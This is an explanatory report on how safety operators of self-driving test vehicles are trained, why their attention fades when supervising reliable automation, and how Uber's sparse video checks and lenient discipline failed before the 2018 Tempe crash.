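Uber rebuilt the course before its cars returned to public roads in December 2018. Operators needed 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before they could drive a test car manually on the road, and further training before they could use self-driving mode. According to the NTSB, the whole course took three weeks or more. Experienced operators who stayed on had to take at least 30 extra hours, mostly on driving skills and communication.

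The 30-hour figure probably isn't a large increase. According to Uber's own 2017 figures, trainees had already spent 41 hours in the classroom and on the track before they drove on public roads, and the old course had also lasted at least three weeks. But the content had changed. The new course covered fatigue, distraction and awareness of the surroundings. It included defensive driving drills meant to break bad habits, and exercises in emergency manoeuvres, parking and reversing. Operators also learned how Volvo's City Safety worked.

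Communication became a separate training subject because the returning second person was to watch the road as well as tag events. Two people can easily duplicate each other's work or each assume that the other has seen something, so the crew had to practise how to talk to each other.

Uber also began requiring operators to sign the phone policy and the disciplinary policy separately, and to pass a medical examination similar to the one for commercial drivers.

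Uber kept its written and driving tests and added annual recertification and remedial courses. According to the NTSB's final report, Vasquez had already attended "recurrent training classes" before the crash. Yet the outside consultants hired to review Uber's safety culture recommended that it add proficiency testing and recurrent training, and its internal audit called for "sufficient pass/fail criteria". The earlier classes and tests were presumably not demanding enough to satisfy either review.

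Uber also moved its training team from the operations department to a new safety department that was independent of the people who developed and tested the ADS. Trainers who answer to the managers of a test fleet may feel pressure to pass trainees so that the cars can go out. Nothing in the NTSB's account shows that this happened at Uber, but the move made it less likely.

### The industry's outline

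AVSC published its voluntary guide in November 2019, the same month the NTSB adopted its findings on the Tempe crash. The guide is the most complete public description of what an operator training course should contain.

AVSC recommends that companies start with candidates who have held a licence for three years and have no serious moving violation in that time. A 23-year-old with one year's experience could have worked for Uber but would not meet this standard, although Uber's rule on serious violations was stricter, covering seven years. AVSC also recommends a drug test, a criminal background check, a short driving assessment, and interviews and questionnaires about what it calls mindset. It favours candidates who like new technology without being "naively confident" in it, and who keep expecting failure after many trips without one. That seems the right attitude to look for, but the guide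 gives no evidence that a questionnaire can identify it.

Training begins with ordinary driving. Recruits learn how the car stops and swerves, practise evasive manoeuvres on a closed course, and study techniques for staying focused and recognising when their attention has slipped. They then drive manually in the kind of area where the automated driving system (ADS) will operate, to learn its junctions and traffic before they judge how the software handles them. They must pass a written exam and a driving test before moving on to the ADS.

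The ADS stage begins in a classroom, where trainees learn the strengths and weaknesses of each type of sensor so that they can adjust their trust as conditions change during a trip. On the track, they first watch the ADS handle scripted scenes, played by actors, whose outcome the instructors already know. This shows them how the system normally behaves. Instructors then introduce situations the system can't handle, and run it with some of its parts degraded, so that trainees learn to spot a fault and take control. AVSC calls this fault-injection training. AVSC allows simulators for the more dangerous scenes, though it cautions that they can't fully reproduce the feel of driving, and it rules out injecting faults on public roads.

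For the track stage, AVSC also recommends frequent, random tests of trainees' responses. The tests are meant to make trainees more aware of their own attention (a form of metacognition) so that they can bring it back to the road. The guide doesn't describe a typical exercise or set a passing standard.

After another written test and a track assessment, trainees go out on public roads under supervision. They may begin as co-pilots or observers, and experienced staff then check their skills in increasingly complex traffic. AVSC accepts the passenger seat as a starting point for learning but also expects someone to verify the trainee's skill in the driver's seat. It recommends at least two people in the car during early-stage testing, so its outline has no stage for learning to work alone. However, it asks companies to update training when their operating procedures change, and a switch to single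 operators would be such a change.

After initial training, companies should periodically re-examine operators on the current hardware and software as well as on basic and defensive driving. Refresher courses include track practice in evasive manoeuvres, because operators rarely need them on the road and would otherwise lose the skill. Remedial training follows a rule violation, a poor review or a long absence. Companies should review the whole curriculum at least once a year.

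The AVSC guide does not specify the number of training hours, a pass mark or how often operators need refreshers. A company could cover every topic in the guide by spending only an afternoon on each. This freedom is defensible, since an experienced bus driver on a short fixed route needs less preparation than a new recruit in a large city. But when a company says it follows the guide, outsiders learn which subjects its course covers and very little about how well its graduates can do the job.

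### How other programmes have trained people

In 2018 Axios found that training across the industry typically took at least a month, so Uber's course was not unusually short. Trainees worked in the classroom and on a test track, learning about the software and hardware and how to switch the system on and off. Argo AI's staged steering faults were an early example of fault injection.

The minibus operators in Oxfordshire received less than two days of training, consisting of a classroom session, familiarisation off public roads, and practice on them. For the second, longer route, they needed only an introduction to the new roads, although two months had passed. The company could keep the course short because of the people it had selected. It recruited through a noticeboard at a bus depot and compared applicants on driving experience, collisions over the past five years and complaints from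 the public. It also wanted people with a positive attitude to the trial, which differs somewhat from the wariness that AVSC looks for. Flower and colleagues concluded that recruits without a background in bus driving might need stricter selection and more training.

Both the trainer and the operators were satisfied with the course, and no operator suggested a change when asked. But the interviews showed that operators disagreed about what the ADS could do and that the course had not prepared them for the bus's position in the lane. The disagreement is worrying because the operators' main decision is when to trust the ADS. Flower and colleagues recommend covering both points in future induction courses. They also suggest that automation engineers stay on the bus for a while after formal training, or at least answer operators' questions by message. In this trial, engineers were often on board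 to watch the technology, so the operators learned much outside the two-day course.

A public research fleet in the United States worked directly from the AVSC guide. *Safety Management Plan* (Carney, Roe and Ahmad, 2021) sets out how the University of Iowa would test an automated shuttle bus on a loop of rural roads and small towns, with a safety operator and a co-pilot in front. The plan devotes 18 pages to basic driver training, including stopping distances, railway crossings, reversing a bus and helping disabled passengers, and ten pages to the ADS. Page counts are a poor measure of teaching time, but the topics show that an operator on a passenger service has a full driving job to learn before adding the automation.

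The Iowa plan shows why operators need to practise takeovers in the actual vehicle. They could disengage the ADS by pressing either pedal, turning the wheel or hitting an emergency button. But they had to use the wheel or brake firmly, and the control might briefly feel as if it was holding its position. Carney and colleagues describe this as expected behaviour. An operator who first felt it in an emergency might well think the takeover had failed.

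The longest course was for operators of self-driving trucks. TuSimple, which was testing about 50 of these trucks, worked with Pima Community College in Arizona on a certificate program. According to TTNews' *Driver Training, Monitoring Could Help Ensure Safe Testing, Deployment of Automated Trucks*, students needed three years of driving experience and took 12 credits of coursework. A full-time student could finish in one semester, but most had to keep working and took two. The first group began in August 2019. Students trained on their own time, before being hired as operators, in return for preferred status with TuSimple and other employers. The college's instructor acknowledged that the jobs might not exist yet.

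The table compares Uber's two courses with the practice Axios described and with AVSC's outline. "Not given" means the published account omits the point, though the course may have covered it.

| | Uber, 2017 | Uber, from December 2018 | Argo AI and others, 2018 | AVSC outline, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | At least three weeks: 7.5 hours in class, 33.5 on the track, 35 on the road | At least three weeks, with 30 hours before any driving on the road | Typically at least a month | No hours set |
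| Track work | Car handling, obstacles, moving dummies | Emergency manoeuvres and defensive driving (location not given) | Yes, details not given | Manual driving first, then the ADS |
| Fault injection | "Error scenarios" on the track | Not given | Yes, on the track | Yes, on the track or in a simulator |
| Attention training | Scanning for hazards, hovering posture | Distraction, fatigue, awareness of surroundings | Not given | Focus techniques, random response tests |
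| Tests | Written and driving tests, then a mentor's approval | Written and driving tests | Not given | Written and driving tests before ADS training, and again before public roads |
| Pass mark | Minimum score, not given | Not given | Not given | None set |
| Refreshers | Recurrent classes, content not given | Annual recertification, remedial courses | Not given | Periodic, including track exercises |

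Uber's 2017 course already had most of what AVSC recommended two years later, though it was weaker on attention and fatigue, and probably on refreshers. Vasquez was also working alone, while AVSC's advice would have put two people in the car. A reviewer using a training checklist drawn up in 2017 might have caught some of these gaps, but would still have found the course fairly complete.

### The SAE standard and the missing measurement

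The 2019 revision of J3018, SAE's guidance for test operators, recommended classroom lessons in defensive driving, situational awareness and self-driving technology, followed by practice on simulators, closed tracks and public roads, according to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*. It also recommended that operators of early prototypes learn emergency handling.

The current version, SAE International's *J3018 202012* (December 2020), incorporates the content of the AVSC guide and upgrades the document from an "information report" to a "recommended practice". It advises companies to pair novices with experienced testers, who can show them how to react in different situations. It also advises managers to explain the rules for testing and documentation, and any update that changes how the vehicle performs.

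Besides training, J3018 covers workload, route selection, pre-trip checks, operator monitoring, debriefs and incident response, according to the blog post *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024). J3018 applies only to operators inside the vehicle, because SAE judged in 2020 that too little was known about remote operators to give even preliminary advice.

The same post recommends J3018 as a minimum for anyone testing on public roads, but criticises it for implicitly assuming that a trained operator makes testing acceptably safe, when companies should also check whether their operators reduce the risk. SAE's description of the standard partly supports this objection, because J3018 doesn't cover collecting or keeping data on operators' performance. SAE treats that as a matter of law and risk management for each company to consider.

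Some measurement would be easy to add to the existing courses. An instructor who injects a fault on a track could time the takeover and record whether the trainee chose the right response. Companies could then publish the results, or at least the pass mark. Such a test would measure takeover skill quite well but would be much weaker evidence about vigilance, because a trainee on a track knows that a fault is coming, unlike an operator on the fiftieth lap of a familiar route.

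### A certificate for operators

Until recently, operators got their qualifications from their employers. Roelker (2020), in *Standardized professional driver certification a reality thanks in part to ATC engineer*, reported that vehicle manufacturers ran their own training and credentials for test drivers and didn't always recognise each other's. An SAE committee began work on a common certificate in October 2016 and published it in May 2020. Examiners grade professional drivers at four levels on skills such as cornering, accelerating and braking, and also consider their consistency, behaviour and attitude. SAE International reaffirmed the certificate in *Driving Level Skill Certification* (2025).

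Six years later, on 20 July 2026, SAE International issued an endorsement for safety operators, the *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026). Candidates take a skills examination with an SAE-certified examiner, in addition to the basic driving certificate. An independent administrator, Probitas Authentication, keeps the records. Operators can show the result to any employer, and test facilities can use it when they hire.

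This addresses a weakness of all the company courses, in which the organisation that needs operators also decides who passes. The endorsement may also cover attention. Bernie Duplan, a US Army engineer on the committee, told Roelker in 2020 that it would cover drivers' cognitive processes as well as their handling of the car. He thought it critical that drivers understand their own mental state and their ability to maintain focus. That was the plan six years before publication. Even if the final exam follows it closely, candidates who know an examiner is watching have a strong reason to concentrate, so the exam tests knowledge and skill better than it tests behaviour on an ordinary night shift.

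## Why do people stop watching a car that drives itself, and can training prevent it?

Rafaela Vasquez had passed her training course, knew the phone ban and had supervised Uber's system for 152 hours, yet she spent about a third of her last drive looking down. People are bad at watching a car that nearly always drives correctly, for at least three reasons. They get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They check a system less once they expect it to work, which is called automation complacency. They also tend to look for other activities when they have nothing to do.

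These mechanisms are hard to tell apart on a real shift, but they call for different remedies. A break can restore an operator's vigilance without changing how much they trust the car. A warning about the car's faults may make a complacent operator more careful, but it probably does little for someone whose attention has faded after two hours of watching.

### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force recruited the British psychologist Norman Mackworth to study its radar operators. He found that they lost about 10 to 15 per cent of their efficiency after only 30 minutes. To study the problem in a laboratory, he built a large dial with a single black pointer that made a small jump about once a second. At irregular intervals, around 12 times in half an hour (roughly one movement in 150), the pointer made a double jump, and the participant had to press a button.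 People typically did this for two hours, and their accuracy dropped markedly after the first 30 minutes. As a result, the armed forces cut radar shifts sharply.

Participants in the clock test had no machine to catch the double jumps for them, so trust in a machine can't explain their misses. Researchers have since observed the same decline in people who watch for computer intrusions, supervise semi-automated trains or monitor industrial plants.

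Operators can also stop paying attention without deciding to. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) distinguishes drivers who use a phone while supervising automation from drivers whose minds wander because the task is monotonous. An operator whose mind has wandered may still be looking straight ahead, with both hands hovering over the wheel as instructed.

A road is more interesting to watch than the dial in Mackworth's clock test, and there are often signs of trouble before it happens. But Mackworth's participants got about 24 signals an hour, while the operator of a fairly good test car may go a whole shift without one. It isn't obvious which difference matters more. The test is good evidence that attention declines, but a poor guide to how quickly a safety operator's will.

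### Expecting the system to work

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, reported one of the founding experiments on complacency. In a simple computer flight simulation, 24 adults used a joystick to keep a target centred and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while software monitored four gauges and corrected any pointer that drifted. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block, and when the software missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

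For some participants, the software caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it alternated between those two rates from one block to the next. The researchers told all participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

In the first ten minutes, the two groups did about equally well. In every later block, the people with variable software caught significantly more of the malfunctions the software missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant software stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the experiment, the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

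Among people with constant software, it made no significant difference whether the software missed two malfunctions per block or seven. The variable group's advantage therefore did not come from having more faults to find. The researchers proposed that people form an opinion of a device when they first use it and stop revising that opinion if the device keeps behaving the same way, whereas variable software keeps them revising it.

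How often the automation fails sometimes matters, though. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) cites another experiment in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, but still did worse than people doing the task manually.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gives a fuller account of the work, with results from 40 people over four half-hour sessions. After about 20 minutes, failure detection differed substantially depending on whether the software's reliability was constant or variable. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both cases.

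Complacency in these experiments therefore looks like a way of saving attention for other tasks. A person who also has a joystick and fuel pumps to manage neglects the gauges because the software usually handles them. Uber created this kind of competing task when it had the person in the driver's seat tag events on a tablet. An operator with no tablet may still lose alertness, because the vigilance decrement occurs even without a second task. In the 1992 experiment, the software left between two and seven faults for the person to find every ten minutes, whereas a safety operator may wait days for one.

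People also trust automation more when a drive feels less dangerous. In *How Can I Trust You?*, an experiment from December 2025, 40 people rated their trust in a driving automation system at 5.72 on average in a low-risk drive and 3.77 in a high-risk one. An operator on a familiar route in good weather, with no recent scares, is in a situation much closer to the low-risk drive, even though the route may be no safer than it was on the first day.

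### Looking for something to do

People who trust a self-driving car feel safe looking away from the road, and boredom makes them want to. A 2021 study, *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, compared drivers with high and low trust in an automated car. The high-trust drivers reported a lower workload and spent more time watching videos. The low-trust drivers looked more often at the road and other driving-related areas, and their wider pupils suggested that they were working harder. Distrust kept people watching, but an operator would have to sustain that extra effort for a whole shift.

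Drivers also look away from the road when they have no video to watch. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of 34 drivers in a simulator built around a real Peugeot 308. The drivers travelled through countryside, roadworks and a motorway traffic jam, partly under manual control and partly under automation, with no unrelated task. They looked consistently at the road when driving manually, but under automation they looked for long periods at a tablet that showed the speed limit, upcoming events and how well the car perceived its surroundings.

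Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues, in which drivers directed 75.4% of their gaze at the road when driving manually and 41.2% under automation.

Drivers who look at a display like this for a long time may be sensibly trying to learn what the car is about to do. In Cai's simulator, the car also alerted drivers when they had to take over, so it was reasonable to watch for alerts. A safety operator can't rely on getting one. The result is therefore a reason for caution about screens in test vehicles, even useful ones, and a ban on phones would not have changed it.

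In this mechanism, unlike in the vigilance decrement, the driver decides where to look. Training can use rules to address that decision more easily than an involuntary lapse in attention.

### Eyes on the road, and still a crash

Much of this research measures gaze, but *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) found that operators who watch the road often still fail to act in time.

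In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation while following another vehicle. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead pulled out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders to supervise had kept the drivers' eyes on the path and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed into the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent these crashes.

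Victor and colleagues explained the crashes as a mismatch of expectations. The drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they had to act, apparently because half an hour of good automated driving had led them to expect that the car would. The Oxfordshire minibus operator made a similar mistake, with much less at stake, by letting the bus mount a kerb because it usually corrected itself.

The 28% figure may overstate the share of drivers who would hit a real stationary car, because it combines two obstacles and a driver might reasonably decide that a garbage bag isn't worth swerving around. But even a few drivers who watched the car and still hit it would be enough to show that people can look at an obstacle without acting to avoid it.

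This limits what a recording of an operator's face can prove. An operator looking at a phone could not have seen the hazard, but a recording of one looking at the road shows only that they could have seen it, not that they noticed it, judged that the car would fail to respond, or prepared to brake. A company that scores its operators only on gaze would give these 21 drivers the highest score until they crashed.

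The study recommended designing automation so that it either doesn't rely on the driver or makes the driver's role unmistakable. A test programme can't do the first, because it puts safety operators in its cars so that it can rely on them.

### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

If people learn to rely on a system because it works, improving the system could make them worse at supervising it. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, accounted for this problem in their proposal for a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular test is acceptably safe. They argued that a supervisor's ability changes nonlinearly with the system's failure rate, so supervision can get harder as the technology matures.

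The danger to other road users depends on errors that nobody catches. Their frequency is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the operator misses. The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any real company.

| | System errors | Share the operator misses | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early system | 1 per 100 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Improved system | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 in 50 | 1 per 50,000 miles |
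| Mature system | 1 per 1,000,000 miles | All | 1 per 1,000,000 miles |

In 100,000 miles, the early system makes 1,000 errors and the operator misses one. The improved system makes only 100 errors over the same distance, but the operator misses two, which makes the test twice as dangerous.

If errors become ten times rarer, the operator's miss rate can rise tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, before the test becomes more dangerous than it was. Eventually the system is so good that it hardly matters whether the operator is awake, as the last row shows, so the risky period is in the middle of the system's improvement.

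The jump in the miss rate is easier to imagine in working hours. At an average of 25 mph, the early system makes an error about once every four hours, so an operator sees one or two on most shifts. The improved system makes one every 40 hours, which is a full working week. On Uber's 11.2-mile loop in Tempe, that would be one error in about 89 laps.

None of this proves that an operator's miss rate rises twentyfold when errors become ten times rarer. The laboratory work gives some support for the direction of the change but doesn't reliably show its size, so the miss rate still needs to be measured. If it only doubled, to 1 in 500, the improved system would have one uncaught error per 500,000 miles, making it five times safer than the early one.

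#### What a company would have to measure

A company would need to know how often its system makes an error that requires a takeover and what share of those errors operators catch in time.

Companies already log takeovers, but these logs are a poor measure of how well operators catch the car's errors. They include the errors that operators caught, along with many cautious takeovers where the car would have coped. They omit errors that an operator missed but that did no harm because the road happened to be empty. To find those, someone has to review recordings of uneventful driving for moments when the car was wrong and the operator did nothing. Engineers can also identify which takeovers were necessary by simulating what the car would have done without each one.

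An overall average would hide the effect that Koopman and Osyk describe. The company should calculate both rates separately for each software version, and preferably also by hour of the shift and level of experience on the route.

It also needs to know how much time each error leaves for a response and how bad the result could be. Koopman (2019) says a credible safety case should show that the supervisor is alert and able to respond in time, that the supervisor manages failures adequately, and that the failures follow a pattern a person can realistically supervise. A system that errs very rarely but gives only half a second's notice would fail the last requirement even with a perfect operator.

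All of this is slow because errors are rare. Suppose the company with the improved system wants to be 95% confident that its operators miss fewer than 1 error in 100. The operators would need to catch about 300 errors in a row, which would take around 300,000 miles at one error per 1,000 miles. By then, the engineers would probably have changed the software several times. A company could get results faster by staging errors on a track, but the operators would be expecting them.

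### Can instruction and practice help?

In the best-known review of complacency research, published in 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation when it is wrong.

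This conclusion fits Parasuraman's participants and Victor's drivers. Both groups had been warned, but they had to weigh the warnings against half an hour or more of a machine working well.

Ordinary practice may even make things worse, because people who practice with a reliable system mostly see it succeed. Practice with a system that fails is more promising. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested 24 people on a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while the rest only heard that it could be wrong. The first group later checked more of the evidence before accepting the aid's advice. The training reduced their complacency, but they still didn't check everything they should have.

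This supports the fault-injection exercises that Argo AI used and AVSC recommends. A trainee who has felt the wheel turn the wrong way can remember that failure during the many trips when nothing goes wrong. But the experiment tested people diagnosing faults on a screen soon after training, while an operator may drive for months without a fault between track days. In the 1992 study, too, variable reliability helped while failures were still occurring several times every half hour. One day of staged faults is unlikely to have the same effect on a shift six months later. If exposure to failures works by keeping people aware that the system may fail, refreshers probably need to be frequent and hard to predict.

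### Error training for bus operators

The Federal Transit Administration's *Interactive PowerPoint Training to Improve Safety Driver Awareness* (2023) describes an attempt to teach attention directly. Connecticut was planning to run three automated buses on a busway just under ten miles long, and researchers at the Volpe Center, a federal transport laboratory, built a laptop course for the buses' safety operators.

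The method is called error training. A trainee makes a mistake, learns why it was wrong, and tries again until they get it right. The course used four real places on the route:

- a junction where a wall hid cross traffic that often ran red lights
- a crosswalk where a concrete pillar could hide a pedestrian
- a dark underpass on a sunny day
- a station where people ran across the busway

For each place, trainees first clicked on the spot where a hazard might appear. Then they chose whether to prepare to steer, prepare to control the speed, or keep monitoring. Finally, they watched a 30- to 60-second video of the road. They could switch to a grid of pictures in which they had to find red cars, but the grid hid the road. They failed if they stayed on the grid for more than two seconds at a time, or looked at it at all near a possible hazard.

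No bus operators were available, so the test used 14 federal employees. Seven took the course, and the other seven learned about a Cadillac's driver-assistance features instead. The trained group's score rose from 41.7% correct to 94%, while the control group's rose from 48.8% to 50%. The trained group improved most on the attention exercise, gaining 89 percentage points compared with the control group's 4.

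The 89-point gain overstates the benefit of the training. To improve that much, the trained group must have passed at most 11% of the attention exercises beforehand, or 3 out of 28. The instructions told people to monitor the road safely while finding the red cars, but trainees seem to have learned about the two-second limit only from feedback. Part of their improvement must therefore come from learning how the exercise was scored, which the control group had no chance to do. Both groups also took the final test on the same four scenes the course had taught.

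The course probably teaches people to take shorter glances and to choose when to take them. Those skills are useful to an operator who has to tag events on a tablet. The Federal Transit Administration also cites randomised trials in which error training reduced crashes. That is much stronger evidence than a score on a laptop test, but the trials studied novices in ordinary cars, who were driving the whole time.

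But a video lasting a minute at most can't test whether someone is still watching after an hour. Mackworth's participants knew what a double jump looked like and still missed some. The project also assumed that the bus would stop safely by itself when it met something it couldn't handle, so an alert operator would mainly save time. The operator of an unproven prototype has to assume that it won't stop safely by itself. The researchers called for the study to be repeated with bus operators.

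The AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) looks at how to get owners of cars with driver assistance to take training, since most never do. The researchers asked people to drive a Ford Mustang Mach-E on a 107-mile route and left training materials in the car without telling them to use any. Half could watch a video while parked, and half could take short interactive lessons at set points along the route. More than 80% of those offered the interactive lessons completed most or all of them. The researchers did not examine whether the lessons made anyone a safer driver.

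Employers can require operators to attend training, so attendance is rarely a problem. The more useful idea for test programmes is to teach operators in the moving vehicle, a few minutes at a time, on the roads where they will work. The researchers placed their lessons on straight stretches with light traffic, because a lesson can itself draw attention away from the road.

### How far the results apply to paid operators

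Almost everyone in these experiments was a volunteer, and many were students or university staff. Safety operators have passed a selection process, know that watching is their whole job, and can lose that job for not doing it. They also watch a real road with real people on it. These differences should make them more attentive than someone spending an afternoon in a simulator, though how well the threat of dismissal works is a separate question.

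Safety operators' expertise probably protects them from inattention less than one might hope. The Federal Transit Administration reports that bus drivers have the same problems with automation as car drivers. Ordinary car owners are a weaker guide to how operators behave, because they buy driver assistance partly to relax. Operators also see more failures than owners do, at least while the prototype is new, and those failures are useful reminders to stay alert.

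The length of the experiments is a bigger obstacle. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (2024) used ten-minute simulator drives and acknowledged that the changes it found might take longer to appear in a real vehicle. Short experiments may therefore exaggerate how quickly a working operator's attention fades on a given day. But they also can't show the effect of months of uneventful trips, so they probably understate how inattentive operators eventually become. Victor's drivers had half an hour to learn that the car could be trusted, while Vasquez had supervised Uber's system for about 300 times as long.

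## What happens to operators who look away?

Under Uber's written rules, operators who used a phone at the wheel were supposed to be fired. At the start of 2018, however, they would most likely face no consequences. Managers seldom watched the recordings, so they probably missed most lapses, and they let about half of the operators they caught with a phone keep their jobs. Lapses that nobody caught usually did no harm, because the car mostly drove correctly without supervision.

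A company gains little from checking more recordings if its managers then forgive what they find, and a severe penalty does little to deter an operator who never expects anyone to check.

### Three levels of infraction

The NTSB's operations file describes a disciplinary policy with three levels.

| Level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "negligence" | Avoidable mistakes, such as hitting a kerb | Remedial training |
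| 2, "serious" | Speeding, running a red light | Possibly remedial training, but another infraction within 90 days could lead to dismissal |
| 3, "critical" | Drugs or alcohol, any physical use of a phone or other electronic device while operating, reckless driving that caused an accident or near miss | Dismissal |

The phone rule at level 3 covered "any physical use" of devices including phones, smart watches and tablets, so even picking up a phone to check the time would count. Read literally, it also covered the tablet on which operators had to tag events, though Uber presumably didn't intend that.

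Uber's separate phone policy was a little softer. It prohibited hand-held devices while driving, and texting or dialling while the car was moving, waiting at a junction or stopped in traffic. Operators could use a mounted, hands-free device for official tasks such as navigation, and could contact the police or emergency services. A breach "could" lead to discipline up to dismissal, whereas dismissal was the stated result under the three-level policy. A manager who caught someone texting could therefore cite company policy to justify either retraining or dismissal.

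As with the phone policy, Uber had no signature from Vasquez on the disciplinary policy. It did have her signed non-disclosure agreement, her consent to a check of her driving record, and an authorisation for video and photographs. The NTSB noted that companies typically issue such policies as separate documents, but Uber had put them in a larger booklet.

She probably knew about the phone ban despite the missing signatures. A Tempe operator whom Uber had fired for using a phone told CityLab (2018) that the ban was "one of our biggest rules". The missing signatures are better evidence that Uber administered the ban casually than that she was unaware of it.

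### A bonus and a clean file

Uber gave Vasquez a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017, based on three criteria: professionalism, collaboration, and "initiative/ownership". Professionalism could include watching the road, but none of the three measures attention directly. Her first two months or so alone in the car also fell in that quarter. Her managers could have formed a fair opinion of her from briefings, driving reports and debriefs without knowing what she did while she was out on the road.

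Her disciplinary file was clean as well. Uber had never reprimanded her, and no colleague had reported her. But Uber kept a record of a video check only when it turned up an infraction, so an operator who had passed 20 checks would have had the same file as one who had never been checked. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings, so her clean file is very weak evidence of how she drove.

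Uber suspended the operator after the crash, but she apparently lost her job because the Tempe site closed, not because the company applied the rule that called for dismissal.

### How often managers watched the video

Uber told CityLab in March 2018 that it monitored operators through spot-checks of the interior footage, self-reports and reports from other operators. It told the NTSB that managers chose recordings at random, but it could not document how often they did so. It also acknowledged that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible infraction. Checks that follow a report aren't random, and they can leave an operator whom nobody suspects unchecked indefinitely.

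This arrangement also depended on the co-pilot, perhaps more than Uber realised. A co-pilot could easily see a phone in the operator's hand. After Uber removed the co-pilot in autumn 2017, an operator's colleagues were in other cars or at the garage. Reports then had to come mainly from the operators themselves, who would be admitting to something officially punished by dismissal. Uber could have made up for the lost reports by watching more video. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person made the effects of Uber's poor oversight worse.

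Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's managers identified 18 operators on video who had broken the phone policy. That count doesn't show how common phone use was, because nobody knows how many recordings the managers watched. CityLab put Uber's workforce at about 400 operators across all its test cities, so the 18 were equivalent to 4 or 5% of them. The true share of operators who broke the policy was probably higher, because managers mostly watched recordings only when someone had complained.

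### What ten frames would have shown

At the time of the crash, the Tempe site had 254 operators, 40 test cars and 16 flight managers, as Uber called its shift supervisors. That's about 16 operators for each manager.

No manager could have watched all the driving footage, but a small sample would have been enough to raise questions. Vasquez drove for 234 hours in the roughly 33 weeks between the end of her training and the crash, or about seven hours a week. If she was typical, each manager's operators produced more than 110 hours of footage a week.

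On the night of the crash, Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Suppose a manager had picked ten frames at random from that footage. Each frame had a 66% chance of not showing a downward glance, so the chance of ten such frames in a row was 0.66^10, or about 1.6%. The chance of at least one downward glance was therefore:

1 − 0.66^10 ≈ 98%

On average, three or four of the ten frames would have shown her looking down.

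The calculation assumes that the manager draws each frame independently and only from the time when the car is moving. Ten consecutive frames from one clip would not be independent, because many of the operator's glances lasted several seconds and all ten frames might show the same one. The calculation also assumes that the picture is clear enough at night to show where she was looking.

One downward glance is weak evidence of inattention, though, because operators had to use the tablet. They tagged events with one or two touches, and after they took over from the ADS, two icons appeared for ten seconds so they could record whether the situation had been hazardous. If an attentive operator looks down 5% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration, ten random frames would include at least one downward glance 40% of the time. A manager who questioned everyone with a single downward frame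 would therefore bother many good operators. Requiring more than one downward frame helps, and so does taking a larger sample.

| A manager asks questions if the operator looks down in | Chance of flagging an operator who looks down 34% of the time | Chance of flagging one who looks down 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 frames | 98% | 40% |
| At least 3 of 10 frames | 72% | 1% |
| At least 5 of 30 frames | 99% | 2% |

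Thirty frames would have distinguished the two operators very well. A manager who checked 30 frames from one shift per operator each week, at five seconds per frame, would need 40 minutes a week for 16 operators, plus the time to retrieve the recordings.

Even an operator who is flagged often might not be using a phone, and the camera could miss a phone that was there. Investigators noticed a slot just below the tablet that could have held a phone steady, where the driver could easily see it but the camera could not. They could not tell whether Vasquez had used the slot.

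Uber's tablet data included every touch, however, so a manager could have compared the downward glances with the log, as the NTSB did after the crash. Long glances with no touches would at least have called for a conversation. The frames would also have shown whether the operator's hands were hovering over the wheel, so a manager could have identified a breach from hands in a lap without guessing what the operator was looking at.

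The 34% figure comes from the fatal drive, and her earlier shifts may have been better. To prevent the crash, a manager would have had to notice something on one of those earlier shifts. If she had never looked away like this before, reviewing them would not have helped. But review could have caught even an occasional habit. If she was badly distracted on only one shift in ten, a manager who checked one randomly chosen shift a week during the 20 weeks she worked alone would have had about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of reviewing at least one of the bad ones.

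### When Uber did catch someone

Uber caught 18 operators using their phones. It fired nine and gave the other nine remedial training, though the three-level policy required firing all 18.

An Uber spokesperson told CityLab that the company had a zero-tolerance policy on digital devices in moving vehicles and had fired roughly a dozen operators for using phones. The NTSB counted nine firings, but the figures don't necessarily conflict, because its count covers 11 months and only the cases that managers confirmed on video. Nine other operators kept their jobs, which is harder to reconcile with zero tolerance.

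Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving division, emailed the division's head, other executives and lawyers about safety. He complained that repeated infractions rarely led to dismissal and that several operators did not seem properly vetted or trained, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). The Information, a technology news site, made the email public and checked its claims with current and former employees. Uber later said its internal safety review had covered the same information.

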